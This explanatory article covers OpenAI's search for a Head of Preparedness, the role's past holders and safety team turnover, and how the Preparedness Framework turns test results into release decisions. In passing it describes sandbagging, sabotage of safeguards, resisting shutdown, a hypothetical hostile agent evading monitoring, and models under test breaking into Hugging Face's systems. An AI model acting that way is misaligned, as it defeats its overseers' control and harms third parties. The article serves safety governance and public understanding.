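# OpenAI's search for a Head of Preparedness and Sam Altman's warning about model risks

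## What the Head of Preparedness is responsible for

OpenAI's Head of Preparedness leads the company's work on measuring whether its most capable AI models could cause severe harm, and coordinates protection against that harm. The post had no permanent holder in December 2025, when OpenAI advertised it at $555,000 a year plus equity. One job board's copy of the listing, OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025), is dated December 18. On December 27, chief executive Sam Altman announced the vacancy on X and warned that models were "starting to present some real challenges", as Rogelberg reported two days later in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (2025). Coverage continued into January with *OpenAI Offers Over Half a Million Dollars for New Head of Preparedness* (2026), dated January 6.

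### Why a developer tests its models before release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Which models qualify changes as the technology improves, but lawmakers need a definition that a court can apply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act each base theirs partly on the amount of computing used in training. OpenAI adopts the legal definitions in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document for complying with those laws, but its Preparedness work does not depend on a compute threshold.

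A frontier model's abilities come from training on very large amounts of text, code and other data, rather than being programmed one by one, and the developer learns what the model can do by trying it. Some of these abilities can be used for both good and harm. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to the engineers who repair them and to anyone who wants to break in, and a model that helps a biologist with laboratory work might also help somebody make a weapon.

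The Preparedness team concentrates on harm that is immediate or irreversible, so OpenAI cannot wait for complaints and then issue a fix, as a company can with an ordinary software fault. Past experience is also a poor guide to such harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the team's work, acknowledges that the company may need significant safeguards against harms that have not yet happened.

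By 2025 there was a more pressing reason for the role. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that its models had until then been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to be dangerous. The company expected this to change soon. A team that had mostly measured the models' capabilities would now have to help design safeguards the company could rely on, which requires planning across many departments and, presumably, someone in charge.

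### From threat model to launch decision

OpenAI divides the work into steps, from imagining possible harms to deciding whether to release a model. In the job listing, OpenAI calls the head the "directly responsible leader" for building and coordinating these steps. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, was in force when the job was listed. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

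The chain starts with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. In an invented example, OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at programming, and a member of the Preparedness team asks what a criminal gang of five non-experts might do with it. One answer is an attack that shuts down hospital networks across a large country. The gang would have to find a zero-day (a software flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about) in a program that most of the hospitals use, write code to exploit it, get in, and spread from machine to machine before anyone noticed. The model could make the difference in the first two steps, because few people have the skills they require, while tools for the last two are for sale.

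The team uses this to decide what to test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. A model trained well to refuse criminal requests might score zero on a hacking test, but the score would be worthless, because a determined gang may find a way around the refusals and use a skill the model still has. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. In the invented case, the testers put the model in a sealed-off network with twenty flawed programs and count how many it breaks into unaided. They set the warning level at eight beforehand, and the model breaks into thirteen.

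OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities after release. The company starts with automated tests because it releases models often and needs tests that keep up. If the results leave doubt, it can do what it calls a deep dive, which may involve expert attackers, outside evaluators, or laboratory studies that take far longer. The final finding is a judgement based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

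A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Against the gang, OpenAI might train the model to refuse to write attack code, add a classifier (a second, smaller model that sorts requests and answers into safe and unsafe), and reserve the model's full skill for security firms whose identity it has checked. Each safeguard needs its own test, such as measuring how many hours hired attackers need to get past the refusals, or how many new accounts a banned user can open before somebody notices. A classifier can fail by missing the gang or by blocking the hospital's own engineers, and in *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, an advertisement for a more junior post, OpenAI asks for someone to reduce both errors. Other safeguards, such as monitoring the model's actions and limiting its access to the internet, address the possibility that the model itself acts harmfully, with no criminal involved.

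Threat modelers then return to estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* lists this duty alongside forecasting new dangers. The results go into two internal documents, one on the model's capabilities and one on the safeguards and the remaining risk, and the launch decision is based on both. The company might release the invented model to the public with attack code blocked and to vetted defenders without the block, order more tests, or hold the model back. How strict OpenAI must be depends on whether the model has reached the High or the Critical threshold. At Critical, the higher of the two, the company needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model.

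When OpenAI releases a frontier model, it publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. By February 2025 it had issued cards for GPT-4o, o1, the video generator Sora and others, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The cards also cover bias and other limitations unrelated to catastrophic risk. For Preparedness, the framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each area it tracks and its reasons for releasing the model. OpenAI may redact or summarise this information where it thinks safety or intellectual property requires it, so outsiders see much of the evidence, but in a form the company has chosen.

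### Who recommends and who decides

The head's responsibility for this chain stops short of its last link. At the end of 2025 OpenAI divided the work as follows.

| Body | Who was in it | Part in a release |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness team | A small research team, without a permanent head | Builds threat models and capability evaluations; coordinates safeguards |
| Safety Systems | The department around the team, under Johannes Heidecke | Builds evaluations and safeguards for the company's models generally |
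| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Safety leaders from across the company | Reviews the evidence and recommends |
| OpenAI Leadership | The chief executive, or someone he designates | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Zico Kolter and three other directors | Oversees, and can delay or halt a release |

Heidecke ran Safety Systems from 2024 until a reorganisation in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. His post and the Head of Preparedness are separate jobs, and OpenAI lists both among the officers who may propose changes to its governance rules.

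The head influences release decisions, though, only by supplying and explaining the evidence. In the framework's appendix on decisions, OpenAI gives roles to the SAG, Leadership and the SSC, but none to the Head of Preparedness by name. The SAG reads the two reports and can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions, but it cannot block anything. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI states has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also sets the budget for the whole preparedness effort. The chief executive can therefore overrule an awkward finding by the Preparedness team even when every internal step has been followed correctly. One merit of the arrangement is that it is clear who made the decision.

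The SSC is the check on that judgement. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 and made it an independent board committee that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members it lists are Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. Altman, who had been a member, left the committee in 2024.

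The formal powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated mission besides profit) controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the company's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC stays with the nonprofit, receives by contract "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and may halt a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice announced the same power in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These powers are firmer than those in the framework of six months earlier, under which the committee could review decisions and ask for reports,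 but only the full board could reverse decisions.

The committee's independence in practice is harder to establish. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board as an observer, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the other Foundation directors, including the rest of his committee, sat on both boards when the new structure began. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter described the power to O'Brien (2025) rather mildly, as an ability to "request delays" until the company meets certain conditions, and declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could matter a great deal or turn out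 to be "just the words on paper". The public evidence at the end of 2025 was consistent with either outcome.

### Severe harm and everyday product safety

Most safety work at a company like OpenAI has little to do with Preparedness, which was one group among several. People ask a chatbot for hateful text, run scams with it, or use it to flood a social network with propaganda. OpenAI calls these problems "non-frontier" risks and reports on them separately. Platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how people use the models, and close accounts that break the rules. The Safety Systems department does both kinds of work. In its answers to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* (2025), a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI described teams in that department that model the risks of harmful content as well as those in the Preparedness Framework. *All of the updates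 from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a report on the two men's later trial, puts the number of people who work on safety across OpenAI at about 200.

The Preparedness team's work stands apart because of the size of the harms it addresses. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the law in mind, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The evidence also differs. Moderators can look at millions of real conversations to see whether last month's rule worked, while the Preparedness team ideally has no real cases to study and must reason from tests and scenarios.

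The two kinds of work share many tools. If the invented gang gets past the model's refusals, the next defence is the same monitoring and account-closing used to catch scammers. The head therefore depends on other teams, and the listed duties include working with the company's monitoring and enforcement staff.

Altman's announcement named two dangers that fall on different sides of this division. The discovery of security vulnerabilities belongs to cybersecurity, one of three Tracked Categories, the risk areas in which OpenAI must measure every model that the framework covers. The other two are biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research or, in the extreme case, does all of it. Effects on users' mental health have no category. The framework mentions emotional well-being only as something OpenAI studies elsewhere, in a passage explaining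 why OpenAI had removed persuasion from the list. Rogelberg reported both dangers as harms that the new head would reduce, but the framework gave the head a method and thresholds only for cybersecurity.

Kolter's committee, at the top of the structure, does not make this division. He told O'Brien that its concerns range from bioweapons and cyberattacks to "the impact to people's mental health".

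## Who led Preparedness before the vacancy, 2023 to 2025

Two people held the title of Head of Preparedness before OpenAI advertised the job. Aleksander Mądry led the team from October 2023 until July 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led it from then until about the end of March 2025. Nobody held the title for roughly the next ten months.

Press accounts of the vacancy differ on who led Preparedness before it. Rogelberg's article in Fortune named Mądry as the previous head and omitted Candela, while SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported that Candela and another executive, Lilian Weng, oversaw the work together. The accounts may differ because OpenAI announced Mądry's appointment but not the later changes, which became public through reporters and LinkedIn.

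### Aleksander Mądry, October 2023 to July 2024

Mądry came to OpenAI on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he is a professor and directs a centre for deployable machine learning. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, part of OpenAI's contribution to the British government's AI Safety Summit, named him as head of a new team. The team would bring together capability evaluations, forecasting and internal red teaming, in which staff attack their own company's models to find weaknesses. It would cover four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion tailored to the individual; and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. OpenAI also asked the team for a policy that would tie test results to protective measures and set up oversight. The company published the first version of that policy, the Preparedness Framework,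 two months later.

The team had to identify risks as well as measure them. OpenAI invited the public to propose catastrophic misuses of its models, offered each of the ten best entrants $25,000 in credits for using the models, and said it would look among them for recruits. Hundreds of people replied, and about 70% of them stressed the models' power to persuade, in scenarios such as online radicalisation. The winning ideas were more varied, and included tampering with patients' doses of medicine and crashing aircraft by breaking into radio frequencies.

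In a forum post, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, an OpenAI employee promised that the team would be the company's main one for assessing catastrophic risk, and named "Tejal and Kevin" as early members. Tejal is presumably Tejal Patwardhan, who became important to the team the following summer. Mądry represented the work in public. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, presented the company's approach to catastrophic risk to a US Senate forum that December. When OpenAI (2024) announced the board's Safety and Security Committee on May 28, it listed him among five staff experts who would sit on it.

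Less than two months later, in mid-July 2024, OpenAI told its staff that Mądry would leave the job to work on reasoning research. The Information broke the news on July 23, calling him a onetime ally of Altman. The company described the new post as a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who had seen the internal announcement thought it looked much less prominent than the old one. Altman responded on X that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports* (2024). OpenAI also said he would continue to do core safety work.

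CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that the reassignment came less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman on July 22 to ask how the company was keeping its public promises on safety. CNBC reported no connection beyond the dates, and the letter is unlikely to have caused the reassignment unless OpenAI knew it was coming. AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI* reported that Mądry later left the company for a venture on the economic effects of AI.

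### Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, July 2024 to March 2025

Altman named Candela and Weng to take over the team "in the meanwhile", as Reuters put it. Later accounts differ on what each did.

Weng already had a larger job as Head of Safety Systems. OpenAI's committee announcement of May 2024 listed that post separately from Head of Preparedness, which Mądry held before he moved. Candela was working in Safety Systems at the time and later used the title Head of Preparedness. Most likely, Weng took responsibility for Preparedness as the senior executive while Candela led the team. Her involvement was brief. She resigned in November 2024, by which time she was vice president of research and safety, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Johannes Heidecke succeeded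 her at Safety Systems, where his work included preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web.

Candela joined OpenAI in March 2024 and took over Preparedness in July, as the press reported. A copy of his professional profile, Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, lists him as Head of Preparedness from March 2024 to April 2025, which would make him head while Mądry still had the job. But March 2024 is also the month he left his previous employer, LinkedIn. In OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), a public conversation, Candela explained that he first joined Safety Systems, in a tiny team working on how people interact with AI, and that the company then asked him to help with Preparedness. The profile evidently combines the two jobs under the more senior title.

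Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Patwardhan managed much of the team's work from that point. She was an OpenAI researcher who had graduated from Harvard in 2020 and had been a member of the original team. Her manager had spent a decade at Facebook, where he built up the applied machine learning group and later worked on responsible AI.

According to the profile, Candela led the writing of the framework's second version, his team produced and oversaw every system card, and he chaired the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). He therefore led both the team that supplied the evidence and the committee that examined it. Natalie Cone, who runs OpenAI's network of outside experts and hosted the 2025 conversation, recalled that the team was "always swamped" because products could not go out until it had finished its work. Her experts had helped the team build specialised tests.

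By his own account, Candela was already finishing his work on Preparedness at the end of 2024. Altman wanted more leaders and offered him a bigger role. Candela had been a manager since 2009 and felt that he talked about technical work he no longer understood, so he asked to become an intern instead. He joined the company's health team, where he wrote code and helped test how well models answer medical questions. In mid-April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had made the change three weeks earlier, which would be late March.

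The internship lasted about three months. Over dinner, OpenAI's chief people officer suggested that Candela become the company's head of recruiting. He must have started in June 2025, the month given in the profile, because he said he was five weeks into the job in the conversation OpenAI posted on July 25. Some accounts date the appointment to July. He returned to technical work in February 2026.

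Candela's account is favorable to OpenAI, and he gave it as a head of recruiting at a company event, to an audience of more than 11,000, many of them hoping for jobs. Still, it is the only first-hand explanation of his departure, and no other account contradicts it. He did not describe a quarrel over safety or a demotion. If his dates are right, OpenAI had about three months' notice that it would need a successor.

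### What replaced the head in spring 2025

OpenAI did not appoint a successor to Candela. Asked about his LinkedIn post, a spokesperson said the company had recently reorganised its safety work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and divided the technical work among several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

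Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the SAG. The spokesperson described her as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", which included judging what safeguards a model needed. The group's leadership would rotate every year to balance accumulated knowledge against fresh views. Agarwal had led it for two months by mid-April, so she took over in about February, while Candela was still nominally Head of Preparedness. That fits his memory of a gradual exit. It also means the SAG was at work before the April 2025 framework, although Obsolete describes the framework as having created it.

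This design had some merit. Candela had in effect helped to evaluate his own team's work, and under the new arrangement someone else chaired the review. A committee can also keep working when a member leaves, which mattered at a company that had just lost two heads of Preparedness in nine months.

Dividing threat models, tests and safeguards among several teams made coordination harder. The chair of a reviewing committee would see how they fit together only when the evidence arrived for review, unless somebody more senior, such as Heidecke, brought them together earlier. OpenAI's December listing is the best evidence that the arrangement fell short, or at least that the company had outgrown it, because the listing again put one person in charge of all three.

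The post had been empty for almost nine months when the listing appeared on December 18, counting from late March 2025. It stayed empty until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic (*OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The vacancy lasted a little over ten months, longer than either Mądry or Candela had spent in the job.

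OpenAI may have meant to do without a head of Preparedness and then changed its mind. In April 2025 the spokesperson presented the new structure as a replacement for the old one and, in the remarks that Obsolete published, did not mention a search. Agarwal's committee and the technical teams continued the work. But for most of 2025, the year in which OpenAI expected its models to start needing serious safeguards, no single person below the level of a department head had the job of coordinating it.

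### The closing of two other safety teams

The changes at Preparedness came during a wider turnover at OpenAI. In 2023 the company had set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and planned to give it 20% of the computing power secured by June of that year. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, as Fortune (2024) reported, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Some of its members moved to other groups at the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike go and that the company had more to do.

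OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team advised on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, who led the team, resigned after more than six years at OpenAI. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, that the world was not ready either, and that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. His economic researchers moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, some projects went to a team called Mission Alignment, and the remaining staff joined other groups.

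Obsolete's *End of an Era* interpreted Brundage's exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was gone, though it said there seemed to be little animosity. Brundage explained his exit more mildly, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be less biased about the industry, and that he thought he had already told the company's leaders much of what they needed to hear. He accepted that a company may reasonably limit what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's publication rules.

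Preparedness tested models that OpenAI was about to release, while Superalignment worked on a problem that lay mostly in the future and AGI Readiness gave advice. OpenAI could close the other two teams without delaying a product, but it had promised to run Preparedness tests before its launches. This may be why the work of Preparedness continued after the team lost its leader. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* records that Kolter, at the later trial between the two men, still counted Preparedness among OpenAI's safety teams and maintained that other groups were doing some of the closed teams' research.

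### Instability or rotation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of future AGI and that only about 16 remained by that August. He thought colleagues had given up one by one as the company turned towards products. OpenAI defended its safety record in response but did not dispute his figures. Goldman also noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the fear of AGI overblown, so they would be unlikely to regret a smaller team.

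A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one time been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with Weng's position as head of a whole department. But the turnover among senior staff is documented. Of the five staff experts OpenAI put on the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, three had left the company or changed jobs within a year: Mądry, Weng and John Schulman, the head of alignment science. The other two, the head of security and the chief scientist, stayed in similar roles, but neither had safety research as his main job.

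The complaint about secrecy is the better supported of the two. OpenAI told its own staff about Mądry's move, but Altman confirmed it publicly only after The Information had published. Candela announced his departure himself, three weeks late. In the month he moved, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced wider duties for three other leaders. The second version of the framework explained the SAG's role without naming its members, and Agarwal's position became public because a reporter asked about it. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it was never clear what the company had promised or who was working on it.

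OpenAI's defence was that it had consolidated its governance and that rotation is healthy. The point about consolidation is partly fair, since one committee with a named chair is easier to hold to account than several overlapping ones, provided that outsiders learn the name. The point about rotation doesn't explain the change in the Head of Preparedness role, because the one-year terms applied to the SAG. Nobody at OpenAI had described the Head of Preparedness as a rotating post, either when Mądry started or when he left. A planned rotation would also normally have a successor.

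It is harder to tell whether the gaps in leadership made the testing worse. Around the time Candela's move became known, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, a description the spokesperson called unfair. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Earlier, it had released its research tool, deep research, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it called the tool a frontier model. Critics could reasonably take these as signs that Preparedness was under strain. But commercial pressure would explain them just as well, and deep research came out in February, when Preparedness still had a head.

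## How the Preparedness Framework decides whether a model may be released

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on April 15, 2025, about three weeks after Candela gave up the Preparedness job. Both versions tie what the company may do with a model to test results, but they do so differently, and much of the argument about the second version concerns what changed.

### The first version, December 2023

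OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered catastrophic risks, which the company defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm "many individuals". It used the four categories that OpenAI had assigned to Mądry's team: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy, which was expanded to include gathering resources and doing AI research independently.

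The Preparedness team also had to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet put on the list.

Each category had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. In persuasion, a low-risk model was about as convincing as a poor article, and a medium-risk model matched an ordinary opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A high-risk model had the influence of a "country-wide change agent", and a critical-risk model could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. In cybersecurity, a model reached medium if it made skilled attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. OpenAI called its thresholds from medium upwards "speculative".

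The team was to score each model twice on the same tests, first without safeguards and then with them. The versions without safeguards included some that the team had trained further for the particular misuse. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. If a model reached high in any category without safeguards, the company had to protect it better against theft. If it reached critical, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a critical-risk task unless told to.

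OpenAI illustrated the rules with a scenario in which the team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model in training will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the chief executive accept the forecast, and training stops until safeguards can bring the risk down to high.

The framework called for the team to repeat its tests whenever effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in method) had more than doubled, and to report every month to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board. It also called for independent auditors to check the scores and for the company to hold a safety drill at least once a year.

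The second score was the weak part of the design, because a low result could mean that the safeguards worked or only that the testers had not found a way around them. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called this method "flawed" and replaced it with separate tests of each safeguard. It also dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in the work. That is an odd description of medium, which had been the highest level allowed for release, though presumably the limit had not yet blocked any model.

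### The five criteria for tracking a risk

The second version covers severe harm, with the same dollar figure as before and "thousands" of dead or gravely injured people in place of "many individuals". A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar policy at Meta:

1. Plausible: it is possible to trace a chain of causes from frontier AI to severe harm.
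2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale above.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, people could not cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with so little skill. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

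The second and fifth criteria probably exclude the most harms. Even a very large harm can fail them if it builds up slowly, has many causes, or depends on how millions of people use a product. Altman's post in December 2025 made it a practical question whether harm to users' mental health could qualify.

OpenAI decided that biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. It had separated self-improvement from the old category of model autonomy, reasoning that a sudden acceleration in AI research would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo.

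Five other capabilities became Research Categories, areas that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. Long-range Autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation means surviving, spreading and resisting shutdown. Sandbagging means performing worse in a safety test than in real use, and Undermining Safeguards covers deception and sabotage of the measures meant to control a model. The fifth is Nuclear and Radiological, which OpenAI moved off the tracked list because much of the knowledge needed is classified and a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

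OpenAI promised to develop threat models and tests for these areas, and to publish summaries where feasible. The areas have no High or Critical thresholds, so a finding in one of them does not stop a release by itself, but it can change how OpenAI treats a model. For example, if testers suspect sandbagging, they must either find a way around it or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

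### The High and Critical thresholds

A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical capability if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". OpenAI defines both thresholds for each Tracked Category.

| Tracked Category | High | Critical | What OpenAI requires at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021 tools offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a human | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
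| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Finds zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without a human, or invents and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
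| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | Security controls |

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a hardened system is one whose owners have worked to make it difficult to attack. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

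OpenAI calls the second sign of Critical self-improvement a lagging indicator and offers the superhuman research agent as the earlier one. Its example of the second sign is an advance like the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 taking only four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The faster pace has to last for several months, so research would already have been moving faster for that long before anyone could confirm the sign.

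At the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be good enough. In April 2025 it had not specified them, and wrote that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one. The first Critical designation came in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), two weeks after the company had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

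OpenAI made some thresholds stricter and others looser. In 2023, a model counted as critical in cybersecurity if it could find zero-days "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever do. The framework now requires finding them in many hardened critical systems, which makes the threshold easier to reach and therefore more protective. OpenAI loosened the biology thresholds by dropping two conditions from the 2023 version, which had rated a model high if it helped an expert develop any new threat and critical if it helped anyone at all make a known one.

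Words such as "many" and "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to judgement. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. The issue became urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. One expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached the Critical threshold. The article also reported a concern that the wording, including the phrase about severity levels, was open to dispute.

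Cybersecurity is the only category in which High capability requires safeguards against the model itself. OpenAI reasons that a model skilled at hacking might get past the company's own sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

Against malicious users, OpenAI can base its case for a model's safety on refusals, monitoring or restricted access. Against a misaligned model, the company can try to show that the model

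- lacks the ability to act alone,
- holds good values,
- follows instructions reliably,
- works under effective oversight, or
- has no means of reaching the outside world.

OpenAI does not need all of these arguments. It needs at least one that adequately covers each plausible known route to severe harm.

The required security controls are more conventional and include strict limits on who can reach a model, encryption, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. They are mainly meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without OpenAI's safeguards.

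### From test results to a decision

OpenAI first has to determine whether the framework applies. It covers any new or updated release that could plausibly cross a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with. That includes every frontier model meant for outside use, and some agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff use. It can also include an old model that OpenAI is about to release in a new way. The SAG decides doubtful cases. The hypothetical model from earlier, which broke into thirteen of twenty flawed programs when testers had set the warning level at eight, is covered because it is a new frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has criticised the reliance on the word "frontier", because companies have used technical definitions of it to avoid publishing evaluations of powerful models.

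The automated tests come next. OpenAI calls the warning level of eight an indicative threshold, because exceeding it suggests but does not prove that the model has High capability. The team puts the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them, in this case that the twenty programs were small and had no defenders. The SAG can then find that the model has or has not crossed the High capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

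The SAG asks for a deep dive. Outside experts give the model a copy of a mail server that thousands of companies use, and within a week it finds two unknown flaws and writes a working exploit for each without help. It fails against a well-defended web browser and the control software of a power station. The SAG concludes that the model is High, because it can automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice, but not Critical, because it succeeded against only one of the three systems.

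Staff have already begun work on safeguards by this time, since OpenAI starts as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold. In December 2025 the company went further and was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*. In its later document for regulators, OpenAI said it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is cautious, but it means outsiders cannot tell from a High label whether OpenAI has found the capability or has only failed to rule it out.

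The second document is the Safeguards Report, in which staff list each way the model could cause severe harm, the protections against it, and the evidence that those protections work. Suppose hired attackers need an average of forty hours to get past the model's refusals, and monitoring catches nineteen of twenty simulated attacks before the attacker spreads beyond the first machine. Those safeguards work reasonably well against criminals. But suppose OpenAI also wants to run thousands of copies internally as programming agents, and when testers train one copy to be hostile, monitoring misses one in five of its sabotage attempts. The report must state that the safeguards are weaker against a misaligned model, and describe the remaining risk and any limits to the evidence.

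The SAG weighs the model's capability, the threat model, the safeguards and any similar models that other companies have already released. Here it recommends a public release with attack code blocked, but finds the internal monitoring too weak. It proposes that staff use only a few copies, without internet access, until the monitoring improves. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a narrow restriction like this is more likely than a general halt.

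Leadership could still allow the thousands of copies. OpenAI must document the SAG's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary, with limits for very sensitive information. OpenAI has also promised to check evidence that emerges after release, such as a hobbyist publishing a trick that defeats the refusals in ten minutes, and to review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. It has not set a deadline for these steps or said when it would withdraw a model.

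All the figures in this example are invented because the framework contains none. OpenAI chooses the indicative thresholds and the tests of each safeguard as it goes along, and the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Stein-Perlman objected that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so he did not consider the document much of a commitment.
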